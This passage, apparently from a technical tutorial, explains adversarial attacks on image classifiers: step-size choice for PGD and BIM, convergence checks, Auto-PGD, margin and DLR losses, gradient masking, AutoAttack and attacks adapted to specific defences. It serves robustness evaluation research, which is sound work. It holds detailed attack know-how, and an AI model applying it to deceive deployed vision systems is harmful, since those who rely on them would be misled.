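| 8/255 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 3.2ε | 64.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 9.6ε | 57.6% |
| 8/255 | 0.05 | 1.59 | 15.9ε | 40.1% |
| 16/255 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1.6ε | 69.8% |
| 16/255 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 4.8ε | 78.7% |
| 16/255 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 8.0ε | 73.2% |
| 32/255 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 2.4ε | 86.8% |
| 32/255 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 4.0ε | 87.5% |

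At ε = 8/255, all three step sizes are large enough to cross the box in ten steps, and the success rate falls as the step size increases. At ε = 16/255, the smallest step size has the lowest success rate, and it is the only one that cannot cross the box in ten steps. The best step size at each bound is between about a quarter and a half of ε.

But these are transfer attacks, so the step size that does best on the seventh detector isn't necessarily the one that raises the loss most on the other six. Testing only three step sizes also gives only a rough estimate of the best one. Eddoubi and colleagues then raised the number of steps from 10 to 30 at the settings they had chosen. This tripled the computation but changed success by at most 4.6 points, so they kept 10.

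### Fixed rules and decaying schedules

Most papers set α by a simple rule. The table compares three common rules with two schedules that shorten the step during the run. One schedule starts at 4ε/(T + 1) and shrinks the step by the same amount each time, and the other starts at ε and halves the step each time.

| Rule | First and last step, T = 10 | Reach, T = 10 | First and last step, T = 100 | Reach, T = 100 |
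|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε/T | 0.1ε throughout | ε | 0.01ε throughout | ε |
| 2.5ε/T | 0.25ε throughout | 2.5ε | 0.025ε throughout | 2.5ε |
| ε/4 | 0.25ε throughout | 2.5ε | 0.25ε throughout | 25ε |
| Linear decay | 0.36ε to 0.036ε | 2ε | 0.04ε to 0.0004ε | 2ε |
| Halving | ε to 0.002ε | 2ε | ε to almost 0 | 2ε |

The rule ε/T gives the shortest steps that can reach the edge from the clean image. It suits BIM if the slopes rarely change sign, but it is too short for PGD. The rule 2.5ε/T lets a pixel cross the whole box with ε/2 of travel to spare. With ten steps, it gives a step size of ε/4. With a hundred steps, the step size falls to ε/40, so the extra steps improve precision. Adding steps while keeping the size fixed at ε/4 doesn't improve precision, because a pixel near an interior peak keeps alternating between the same two values.

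A decaying schedule can cover a long distance and still end with a short step. The halving schedule does this well for a single pixel whose loss has one peak. The pixel starts at most 2ε from the peak. A step of ε towards the peak leaves it at most ε away, a step of ε/2 leaves it at most ε/2 away, and after ten steps it is within ε/512. Ten equal steps must each be ε/5 long to cover the same distance, and they guarantee only that the pixel ends within ε/5 of the peak.

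This guarantee holds only if the peak stays fixed, but in a network the best value for one pixel changes as the others move. After five halving steps, the remaining steps add up to less than ε/16, so a pixel whose slope changes sign at that point can hardly move back. Linear decay leaves more room for late corrections but is less precise at the end. Both schedules fix the decay in advance, so they shorten the steps even when long steps are still raising the loss quickly.

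### Checking whether the attack has converged

The simplest way to check whether an attack takes enough steps is to plot the loss after each step and see whether it has levelled off. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) did this for PGD with 20 steps of size ε/4 on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing, one trained normally and two trained adversarially at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The loss levelled off before the last step, and Durgule concluded that 20 steps were enough.

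Twenty steps of ε/4 can cross the box two and a half times, so the attack could move far enough. But the loss can level off because the attack is alternating between points, not because it has converged. In the one-pixel example, the loss stays at 0.24 indefinitely although it could reach 0.25. Repeating the run with shorter steps would distinguish alternation from convergence, but the study uses only one step size for each bound.

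Another of Durgule's measurements suggests that a step size of ε/4 may not suit all the networks equally. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At ε = 0.1, the similarity between successive gradients at the first step averaged 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 but only 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The second network's gradient therefore changed direction sharply over a single step, at least early in the attack, so shorter steps might have helped there.

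Durgule also warns that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, since the two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses, 0.39 and 0.44, but had robust accuracies of 8% and 68%. However, the losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, so the similar losses are unsurprising.

The stationarity gap is a more direct test of convergence. It is the Frank-Wolfe gap described earlier, ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g, and a tester can compute it at the end of any attack from the gradient g at the final image. Written pixel by pixel, it is the sum of

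|gᵢ| × (ε − δᵢ sign(gᵢ)).

Each term is the size of a pixel's slope multiplied by the distance to the edge that the slope points towards. A term is zero if the slope is zero or the pixel is at that edge. The gap is therefore zero only if no small move inside the box raises the loss to first order.

Take the toy loss J = a − a² + b from the section on BIM, with ε = 1. Its highest value in the box is 1.25, at (0.5, 1). Here are three runs of ten sign steps from (0, 0):

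| Step size | Final point | Slopes | Gap | Loss still to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | (0.4, 1) | (0.2, 1) | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

In the first run, the whole gap comes from b, which is still moving towards its edge when the steps run out. In the second, it comes from a, which is alternating around its peak. A tester can tell these cases apart in a real attack by checking whether the pixels that contribute most to the gap kept the same gradient sign over the last few steps. The attack needs more or longer steps if they did, and shorter steps if their signs keep changing.

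The gap doesn't estimate how much loss the attack has missed. One more step of 0.2 in the second run takes a to 0.6. The loss doesn't change, but the gap rises to 0.32 because the slope now points to the far edge, at −1. If the loss is concave in the box, as this toy loss is, the missed loss can't exceed the gap, but this isn't guaranteed for a network.

Near black or white, the pixel range may stop a pixel before it reaches the edge of the ε-box, so the formula should use the distance to whichever limit is nearer. Otherwise a pixel stuck at full brightness adds to the gap even though it can't move. The gap scales with the loss, so dividing it by ε‖g‖₁ makes results easier to compare. For the three runs in the table, this gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.

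A gap of zero can also mean that the attack never moved. Xu and colleagues attacked vision-language models by maximising the squared difference between the image encoder's outputs for the altered and clean images. They used up to 500 steps for BIM, and at every setting the steps could add up to at least 20ε. But the squared difference has its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero. FGSM and BIM, as written in the paper, would therefore leave the image unchanged, however many steps BIM took. Accuracy did fall in many of their tests, so the code must have differed from the written algorithms or picked up rounding errors, which the sign function turns into full-length steps. PGD avoids the problem because it starts at a random point.

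Testers can also run the attack for longer to see whether accuracy falls. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, planned such a comparison for a new defence, using PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps and five restarts at ε = 8/255. If α stays at ε/4, the longer runs may only repeat the same alternation, so unchanged accuracy is weak evidence of convergence. Shrinking α as T grows also tests whether the steps were too long.

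### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed a version of PGD that chooses the step size during the run. They had three complaints about ordinary PGD. Its step size is fixed, it behaves the same way whether it has 20 steps left or 900, and it takes no account of whether the loss is still rising. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) begins with very long steps, to explore the box, and shortens them when progress is poor. The tester chooses only the number of steps. Under a max-norm bound it works like this:

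1. Take a sign step of 2ε from the starting image and clip. Since the box is 2ε wide, this puts every pixel with a non-zero slope on an edge, unless the pixel range stops it first.
2. At each later step, compute where an ordinary sign step of the current size η would lead: z = Clip(xₖ + η sign(g)).
3. Combine this move with the previous one, then clip again: xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).
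4. Keep a copy of the image with the highest loss so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve η. If η is halved, continue from the best image so far instead of the current one.
6. After the last step, return the best image.

The third instruction is a form of momentum that carries over part of the image's last movement, whereas MI-FGSM adds up past gradients. If clipping doesn't affect a pixel and the slope keeps its sign, the pixel soon moves by η at every step, since 0.75η + 0.25η = η. If the slope instead changes sign at every step, the size of the moves settles at 0.6η, since 0.75η − 0.25 × 0.6η = 0.6η. Momentum thus shrinks back-and-forth moves without slowing down pixels that move steadily.

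APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles that the first would miss. If the loss rises slightly three times and then falls back to where it started, exactly 75% of the steps raise it, but the attack makes no progress. Because the second condition applies only if η stayed the same at the last checkpoint, only the first condition can shorten a newly halved step at the next checkpoint.

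The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later period is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total, with a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The table shows how many steps in each period must raise the loss to avoid meeting the first condition, and the smallest possible step size if APGD halves it at every checkpoint.

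| Steps | Length of period | Rises needed | Shortest possible η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 22 | 17 | 2ε |
| 23–41 | 19 | 15 | ε |
| 42–57 | 16 | 12 | ε/2 |
| 58–70 | 13 | 10 | ε/4 |
| 71–80 | 10 | 8 | ε/8 |
| 81–87 | 7 | 6 | ε/16 |
| 88–93 | 6 | 5 | ε/32 |
| 94–99 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 |

Even on this fastest schedule, a pixel can cross the whole box within any of the first four periods. APGD therefore allows much larger corrections late in the attack than a schedule that halves the step size after every step.

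The one-pixel loss a − a², with ε = 1 and a start at zero, illustrates this exploration. The first step takes a to 1, where the slope is negative. The second step, which combines the new direction with momentum, takes a to −0.25, and the third takes it to 0.375, where the loss is 0.234. After that, a settles into a cycle close to 1, −0.33 and 0.33, in which only one step in three raises the loss. Because so few steps raise the loss, APGD halves η from 2 to 1 at the first checkpoint and returns to 0.375, the value with the highest loss so far.

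Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD using the same momentum on adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On 1,000 test images, they ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, and APGD with six budgets, from 25 to 1,000 steps. APGD reached a higher loss at every budget and almost always a lower robust accuracy. The loss under PGD levelled off after a few steps, except with extremely short steps, which did not reach a higher final loss. When APGD had more steps, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. The slower start comes from the checkpoints, which keep the step size at 2ε for the first 220 steps of a 1,000-step run.

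They then tested 43 networks trained to resist max-norm attacks. For each network, they compared APGD with the best of six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), each with and without momentum. All the attacks had the same number of steps. With cross-entropy loss, APGD was the stronger attack on 32 of the 43 networks. The comparison is demanding because a tester using PGD would have to run all six versions to find the best one.

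APGD's average gain over a well-chosen fixed step is small, however. Among the versions of PGD, the one with momentum and a step of ε/4 was most often the best. Average robust accuracy over the 43 networks was 54.84% under that attack and 54.00% under APGD. APGD's main benefit is that a tester doesn't have to find the right step size for each network.

On most of the networks where a fixed step beat APGD, the extreme step of 2ε worked best, which Croce and Hein attribute to gradient masking. Steps of 2ε probably help there because they move pixels from one end of their allowed range to the other, so the attack tries many distant images instead of following local gradients, which are unreliable in these networks. If 2ε beats shorter steps by a wide margin, the tester should suspect that the gradient is unreliable before crediting the defence.

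The same experiment shows that the choice of loss can limit an attack more than the step size does. When Croce and Hein kept PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 but replaced cross-entropy with a loss from Carlini and Wagner, average robust accuracy fell from 54.84% to 50.42%, about five times the drop from switching to APGD.

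## Choosing the loss, and why a weak loss makes a model look robust

BIM and PGD follow the gradient of whatever loss the attacker chooses. The usual choice, cross-entropy, can have a gradient that is zero or points the wrong way even when the box contains adversarial examples. The attack then fails, and the tester counts the image as correctly classified.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

Let zᵢ be the logit of class i, pᵢ its softmax probability and y the true class. Croce and Hein write the input gradient of cross-entropy as

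∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, where the sum runs over the wrong classes.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as

∇L = Σ pᵢ∇(zᵢ − z_y).

Each wrong class contributes the direction that raises its logit relative to the true class's logit, multiplied by the wrong class's probability. In the toy classifier with logits 4x₁ for cat, 2x₂ for dog and 0 for fox, dog contributes 0.245 × (−4, 2) at the starting image and fox contributes 0.090 × (−4, 0). The sum is (−1.34, 0.49), as before.

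Multiplying the loss by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of any gradient component, so the attack stays the same. Multiplying the *logits* by a positive constant also leaves the predicted label unchanged, but it changes the relative weights of the wrong classes. Dog has 2.7 times the weight of fox when the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and about 10¹³ times when they are multiplied by 30 to give 60, 30 and 0. The larger the logits, the more the gradient depends on the most likely wrong class and the less it depends on the others.

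### How rounding stops the attack

In exact arithmetic, the gradient of a very confident network is tiny but not zero, and a sign step needs only its sign. But computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, with about seven significant digits. If the true class's logit is 30 above the next one, the runner-up's probability is e⁻³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the true class's probability is so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1. The factor p_y − 1 then becomes 0, so the true class's logit no longer contributes to the gradient. This happens at any gap above about 17.

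The probability of the runner-up is still far above the smallest positive number that a 32-bit float can hold, so the gradient is nonzero. But it is wrong, because it includes the directions that raise the wrong logits and omits those that lower the true one. In the toy classifier with all logits multiplied by 30, x₁ affects only the cat logit, so its computed slope is 0. With ε = 0.2, BIM therefore brightens the second pixel and leaves the first unchanged. It ends at (0.5, 0.7), where the logits are 60, 42 and 0 and the classifier still predicts "cat". The correct signs lead to (0.3, 0.7), where the classifier predicts "dog".

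When the gap exceeds about 104, the runner-up's probability also rounds to 0. Every slope is then zero, so FGSM and BIM return the clean image, and PGD stays at its random starting point unless the gap is smaller there. In 64-bit arithmetic, the two limits are about 37 and 745 instead of about 17 and 104.

A defence can produce such gaps unintentionally. Defensive distillation trains a network on the probabilities of an earlier network and divides the logits by a constant T during training. Removing the division afterwards leaves the logits about T times larger than normal. Carlini and Wagner found that with T = 100, the average sum of the absolute logits rose from 5.8 to 482, and most gradients rounded to zero. In the original tests on MNIST, the attack's success rate had fallen from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use a different loss, succeeded on every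 image.

They also point out that dividing the logits by T again would fix the older L-BFGS attack. The same division didn't fix FGSM, and they could not explain why. This loss of gradient, called saturation, may therefore not have been the only obstacle for FGSM.

Croce and Hein ran a similar check on a CIFAR-10 defence by dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 before each attack. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits sharply lowered the measured robust accuracy, although it didn't change the classifier's predictions.

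### Choosing the scale automatically

A tester doesn't know in advance how much to divide the logits by. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives a scale from the logits. Before each step, the method multiplies all logits by c = t/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two largest logits and is treated as a fixed number when computing the gradient. With t = 1, the value used by an earlier method, MIFPE, the toy classifier's logits of 60, 30 and 0 return to the original 2, 1 and 0.

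Their analysis concerns the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the top two classes. For an image that the network still classifies correctly, its size is proportional to

g(t) = c(1 − p₁),

where p₁ is the largest probability after scaling. A rounding error does the least relative harm when g(t) is large. A very small t makes c small, and a very large t makes 1 − p₁ small, so the best value, t*, lies in between. Yu and colleagues recompute t* at every step and call the resulting loss T-MIFPE. They describe the equation for t* as linear in t, which it isn't, because the probabilities also depend on t, but a numerical search can find the maximum.

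In the multiplied toy classifier, g is 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ without scaling and 0.011 with scaling at t = 1. The best value of t, about 1.14, increases g by only another 1%, so almost all of the benefit comes from scaling and very little from tuning t. This fits the main tests, where MIFPE and T-MIFPE never differed by more than 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

The tests used PGD with 100 steps. These are four of the CIFAR-10 networks, all at ε = 8/255:

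| Network trained with | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.18% | 60.51% | 60.09% | 60.04% |
| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

The first network classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly. The attack with cross-entropy lowered this accuracy by only 2 points, whereas AutoAttack lowered it by 42. Scaling the logits removed nearly all of that difference. On the last network, accuracy under T-MIFPE was still 7 points higher than under AutoAttack, so numerical error was not the main problem there.

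Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement on all the networks to smaller rounding errors. That explanation is convincing for the first network. On the others, T-MIFPE gained between 0.6 and 3.2 points over cross-entropy, and the gain could also come from scaling the logits, which changes the weights of the wrong classes and hence the direction of the gradient, even in exact arithmetic. Running unscaled cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would separate the two effects.

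### Margins and the difference-of-logits ratio

Other losses avoid saturation by leaving out the softmax. The table gives their values for the toy classifier before and after multiplying the logits by 30. The wrong class with the highest logit is j, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits.

| Loss | Formula | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 60, 30, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln p_y | 0.41 | 0 after rounding |
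| Logit margin | z_j − z_y | −1 | −30 |
| Probability margin | p_j − p_y | −0.42 | −1 after rounding |
| Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) | (z_j − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both margins are positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, whereas a rise in cross-entropy doesn't guarantee an error. The logit margin also avoids saturation, since its gradient, ∇(z_j − z_y), doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident. But it still depends on a single wrong class, so the attack moves towards the current runner-up even if that class can't be reached within the perturbation bound and another can.

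The probability margin depends on every class through the softmax, but it saturates like cross-entropy. When Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for finding the smallest adversarial change to MNIST images, a version of the probability margin succeeded for only 44% of random targets under one way of enforcing the pixel range. The logit margin and cross-entropy both succeeded for 100%, and the logit margin needed smaller changes. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, however, Sriramanan and colleagues found that PGD was stronger with the probability margin than with the logit margin.

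Saturation can explain the difference, because adversarial training tends to make networks less confident. GAMA, an attack that combines the probability margin with an extra term, did no better than cross-entropy on the network trained with neural level sets, leaving its accuracy at 79.69%.

Croce and Hein proposed DLR because its value stays the same when all the logits are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive number. Neither operation changes the classifier's decisions, so neither should change the attack. Multiplying the logits does change the logit margin, and Croce and Hein warn that an extreme scale could in principle mask its gradient. But a sign step uses only the sign of each gradient component, so the scale could mask the gradient only by making the numbers underflow or overflow.

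The denominator of DLR has a drawback, because the attack can raise the ratio by lowering the third-largest logit, which brings the model no closer to an error. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and brightening a pixel raises the second logit at a rate of 1 and the third at a rate of 3. Brightening the pixel would narrow the gap between the top two logits, but it would also lower DLR at a rate of 0.25, so the attack darkens the pixel instead. DLR also needs at least three classes.

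Croce and Hein compared the losses on the 43 networks from their tests of Auto-PGD (APGD), the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Average robust accuracy was as follows:

| Loss | PGD with momentum, α = ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The two alternatives, the logit margin and DLR, performed similarly on average, but DLR's worst failures were less severe. On one network, accuracy was 21 points higher under the logit margin attack than under the DLR attack. The logit margin's largest advantage over DLR on any network was 5 points.

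Cross-entropy is still useful despite both averages, since it beat the logit margin on two of the four networks in the table from Yu and colleagues. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also finds that margin loss is the most reliable on average but sometimes does worse than cross-entropy. It proposes switching losses during a single run. Combining cross-entropy with the logit margin lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and combining it with DLR lowered accuracy by 1.39 points.

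### One run for each wrong class

A single-pixel example shows how the logit margin can lead an attack toward a class it cannot reach. Let a be the change to the pixel, between −1 and 1. Relative to the true class, one wrong class has a logit of 0.5a − 0.6 and the other has −0.7a − 0.6. The first class is still 0.1 below the true class at its highest point, a = 1, while the second is 0.1 above the true class at a = −1.

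PGD on the logit margin moves right from any start above 0 and left from any start below it. A single random start therefore fails half the time, and two find the error 75% of the time. Cross-entropy does somewhat better here because it weighs both classes. It leads to the error from any start below 0.28, so two starts succeed 87% of the time.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes a multi-targeted attack that does not depend on a lucky starting point. The attack makes a separate run for every wrong class t, maximising z_t − z_y, and counts the image as misclassified if any run produces an error. In the example, the run for the second class moves left from every starting point. The paper includes a similar example, and a more extreme one in which two ordinary runs succeed only 25% of the time.

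They prove that the method always finds the best attack on a linear classifier, given enough runs to cover every wrong class. For a linear classifier, each difference z_t − z_y is a linear function, so it has no lower peaks where a run could get stuck. The logit margin is the largest of these differences, and it can have a separate peak for each wrong class. In a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starts found 96.16% of the errors that existed. When only one wrong class was within reach, it found 92.39%. A robust classifier is likely to have few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is likely to miss a larger share of errors on the models where testers most need a strong attack.

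The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues could construct networks on which ordinary PGD does better. On real networks, multi-targeting was usually stronger. It lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues to 44.03%, compared with 45.8% for 20 steps of PGD. Multi-targeting doesn't help when the gradient of each logit is itself misleading. It also takes 9 runs for ten classes and 999 for ImageNet, so testers often target only the few most likely wrong classes.

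### Gradient masking and one-step training

Saturation is one form of gradient masking, in which a vanishing gradient hides adversarial examples. Training can also produce a gradient that is large and points the wrong way. Sriramanan and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | BIM, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
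|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.30% | 15.98% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| On FGSM images | 92.89% | 96.94% | 0.82% | 0.00% |
| On PGD images | 82.67% | 54.60% | 51.15% | 47.35% |

The box around every test image that the second network classified correctly contains an adversarial example, but a tester who ran only FGSM would conclude that the network was almost perfectly robust. The network was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which would not happen if the attack worked.

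Each training step computes an FGSM image and adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. That loss can fall because the network becomes robust, with a low loss throughout the box. It can also fall because the loss surface curves so that the gradient at the clean image points to a place where the loss happens to be low. The second way requires changing the loss in only a small part of the box, and it lowers the training loss just as much.

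The toy loss a − 2a³, used earlier to explain random starts, has this shape. At the clean image, a = 0, the slope is positive, so FGSM steps to a = 1. The loss there is −1, lower than the 0 at the clean image. BIM and PGD take smaller steps and end at points with a higher loss. Once a network's loss has this shape, further FGSM training can't correct it, because every training image comes from the end of the full step, where the loss is low. The direction of an FGSM step also depends on the true label, so a network may learn to recognise the label from the pattern of the perturbation.

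PGD training makes this kind of hiding harder, because the loss would have to be low wherever a path of many small steps ends, from many different starting points.

One-step training doesn't always fail. Sriramanan and colleagues also tested a method that starts from a random point, takes a smaller step and stops training early. With ResNet-18, it reached 43.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 44.57% for PGD training. With a larger network it reached only 43.14%, which they attribute to catastrophic overfitting, in which the failure suddenly returns during training. Their own one-step method penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, which makes the loss smoother around each image. It reached 47.30% with ResNet-18 and 50.27% with a larger network.

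Margin losses and DLR restore a saturated gradient, but this is the only form of gradient masking that the choice of loss helps with. A single step still can't follow a loss that curves along the way. In that case the attacker needs more steps, more starting points or an attack that doesn't use gradients.

### AutoAttack

A failed attack doesn't prove that no error exists, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. For the network trained with neural level sets, 79.12% and 39.77% are both valid upper bounds, and the true figure may be below 39.77%.

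Running several attacks tightens the upper bound if the tester counts an image as correctly classified only when it survives all of them. Two attacks that each leave 60% accuracy leave 60% together if they break the same images, but only 20% if they break entirely different ones. Attacks that fail for different reasons are therefore the most useful to combine. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack on this principle, with no settings for the tester to tune. It has four parts:

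- APGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- APGD on a targeted version of DLR, with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It treats the network as linear around the current image and keeps its steps close to the clean image. It also makes 100 steps for each of nine classes.
- Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

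The targeted version of DLR replaces z_j with the logit of the target class, z_t. It also needs a new denominator, because with the original one, a target in third place would make the numerator and denominator equal in size and fix the loss at −1. Croce and Hein therefore use the largest logit minus the average of the third- and fourth-largest as the denominator.

AutoAttack was run on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the accuracy was more than 10 points lower. Most of the papers had relied on PGD or weaker attacks.

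The parts differ in strength from one defence to another. In tests by Sriramanan and colleagues, FAB was stronger than APGD with untargeted DLR on nine of ten CIFAR-10 defences, though it took about six times as long as their own PGD-based attack. Square Attack is usually weaker than attacks that use gradients. If it finds more errors than they do, the gradients are probably misleading.

### The highest results on CIFAR-10

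The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 had 73.71% accuracy under standard AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. In 2026, Habibi and colleagues reported 76.63% for a network trained without any adversarial examples. Its internal units behave like coupled oscillators that start in random states, so the same image can produce different outputs. Because of this randomness, Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack-rand, a version for random classifiers, and averaged the gradient over 20 random runs at each step. The two figures come from different tests, so the higher one doesn't break the record.

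The second figure is also not the lowest upper bound for its network. PGD with 100 steps and five restarts left 76.10% of the images correctly classified, but when Habibi and colleagues computed adversarial images on a different network, a ResNet-50, their own network classified only 70.59% of them correctly. A transfer attack should be weaker than one that uses the network's own weights, so each direct attack must have missed errors on more than 5% of the images.

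Habibi and colleagues defend their result by noting that accuracy was 81.81% under Square Attack, higher than under the gradient-based attacks, and that accuracy under PGD kept falling as they added steps. These results suggest that the gradient carries some information, but they don't show that it is accurate enough to find most errors. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks designed for their network might lower its accuracy further. Their own tests show that the network's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, and counting an image as correct only if it survives both the direct and the transferred attacks would probably give a lower figure.

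### Attacks adapted to the defence

AutoAttack attacks every defence in the same way, which makes it easy to evade, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the toy classifier. Rounding makes the output change in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives AutoAttack's three gradient-based parts no direction to move in. An attacker who knows about the rounding can keep it when computing the output but ignore it when computing the gradient. At ε = 0.2, this gives the correct signs and leads to (0.3, 0.7), which rounding doesn't change and the classifier labels "dog".

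According to Sriramanan and colleagues, later researchers broke many defences with such components using smooth approximations of this kind. They averaged the gradient over many random draws when attacking defences that add randomness. Yu and colleagues write that attacks that work well on single networks can still make defences that combine several networks look considerably more robust than they are.

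Tuning PGD can strengthen it even against an ordinary network. Gowal and colleagues report that the common settings, cross-entropy loss and a fixed step of about ε/10, were never the best on any network they tested over a year. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, carefully tuned ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21%, slightly lower than the 88.36% under Gowal and colleagues' multi-targeted attack.

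The argument for a fixed test is that an adapted attack depends on the skill and effort of its designer, who often also designed the defence and has little to gain from breaking it. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow published advice on evaluation could overestimate robustness. A fixed test subjects every defence to the same minimum scrutiny, so the results can be compared. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as that minimum, not as the strongest possible attack, so testers still have to look for anything in a particular defence that might make AutoAttack overestimate its robustness.

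## How a second loss term changes a sign-based step

Many attacks built on BIM and PGD pursue two aims at once. Besides the main loss L, they have an extra term R, which may help the search for an error or keep the altered input acceptable in a way that the max norm doesn't measure. The usual objective is a weighted difference:

maximise L(x + δ, y) − λR(x + δ),

where the weight λ is a positive number and R is something the attacker wants to keep low. A term that should be high enters with a plus sign instead. If g is the input gradient of L and r is the input gradient of R, each step moves the image by

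α sign(g − λr).

In a sign-based step, a small weight λ on the second loss term usually changes nothing, and a larger λ makes some pixels move the opposite way. If the step used raw gradients instead, any positive λ would change its direction a little.

### When a coordinate reverses

If gᵢ and rᵢ have opposite signs, the move that raises L also lowers R. Subtracting λrᵢ makes the combined slope steeper but leaves its sign alone. If gᵢ and rᵢ have the same sign, the two aims conflict at that coordinate, and

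gᵢ − λrᵢ = sign(gᵢ) × (|gᵢ| − λ|rᵢ|).

Let g be the gradient of the main loss L and r the gradient of the extra term, so that the step follows sign(g − λr). The extra term reverses the step at pixel i only if gᵢ and rᵢ have the same sign and λ|rᵢ| exceeds |gᵢ|. The threshold is therefore λ = |gᵢ|/|rᵢ|, at which the pixel doesn't move. If a pixel has no effect on L, its threshold is zero and the extra term alone determines its direction.

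Suppose g = (4, −2, 0.5, 0.1) and r = (1, 1, 1, −1). The second and fourth coordinates never reverse, because g and r have opposite signs there. The third coordinate has a threshold of 0.5, and the first has a threshold of 4. The table gives the step and linear estimates of how the step changes each loss term.

| λ | Direction of the step | Change in L | Change in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | (+, −, +, +) | +6.6α | 0 |
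| 0.5 to 4 | (+, −, −, +) | +5.6α | −2α |
| Above 4 | (−, −, −, +) | −2.4α | −4α |

Weights of 0.6 and 3.9 give the same step. A weight above 4 gives the step an attacker would take to lower R while ignoring the main loss.

Reversing the step in coordinate i lowers the main loss by 2α|gᵢ| and R by 2α|rᵢ|. As λ rises, coordinates reverse in increasing order of |gᵢ|/|rᵢ|, the main loss given up per unit reduction in R. The third coordinate gives up α of main loss to lower R by 2α, while the first gives up 8α for the same reduction, so the third reverses before the first. Because a photograph has many coordinates with varied thresholds, the share that reverse usually rises fairly smoothly with λ. To check whether an extra term changes the steps, a tester can compare sign(g) with sign(g − λr) at a few steps and count the coordinates that differ.

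### Rescaling the main loss

Multiplying the loss by 10 doesn't affect BIM or PGD when the loss is the whole objective. When there is an extra term, multiplying only the original loss by 10 raises every threshold by the same factor. In the example, the thresholds become 5 and 40, so a weight of 1, which used to reverse the third coordinate of the step, no longer reverses any coordinate.

The scale of the gradient also varies from image to image. In the toy classifier with classes cat, dog and fox, multiplying the logits by 30 shrinks the exact slopes from around 1 to about 10⁻¹¹. At any ordinary weight, an extra term with slopes near 1 would determine the sign of the step at every pixel, and the attack would do little to cause an error.

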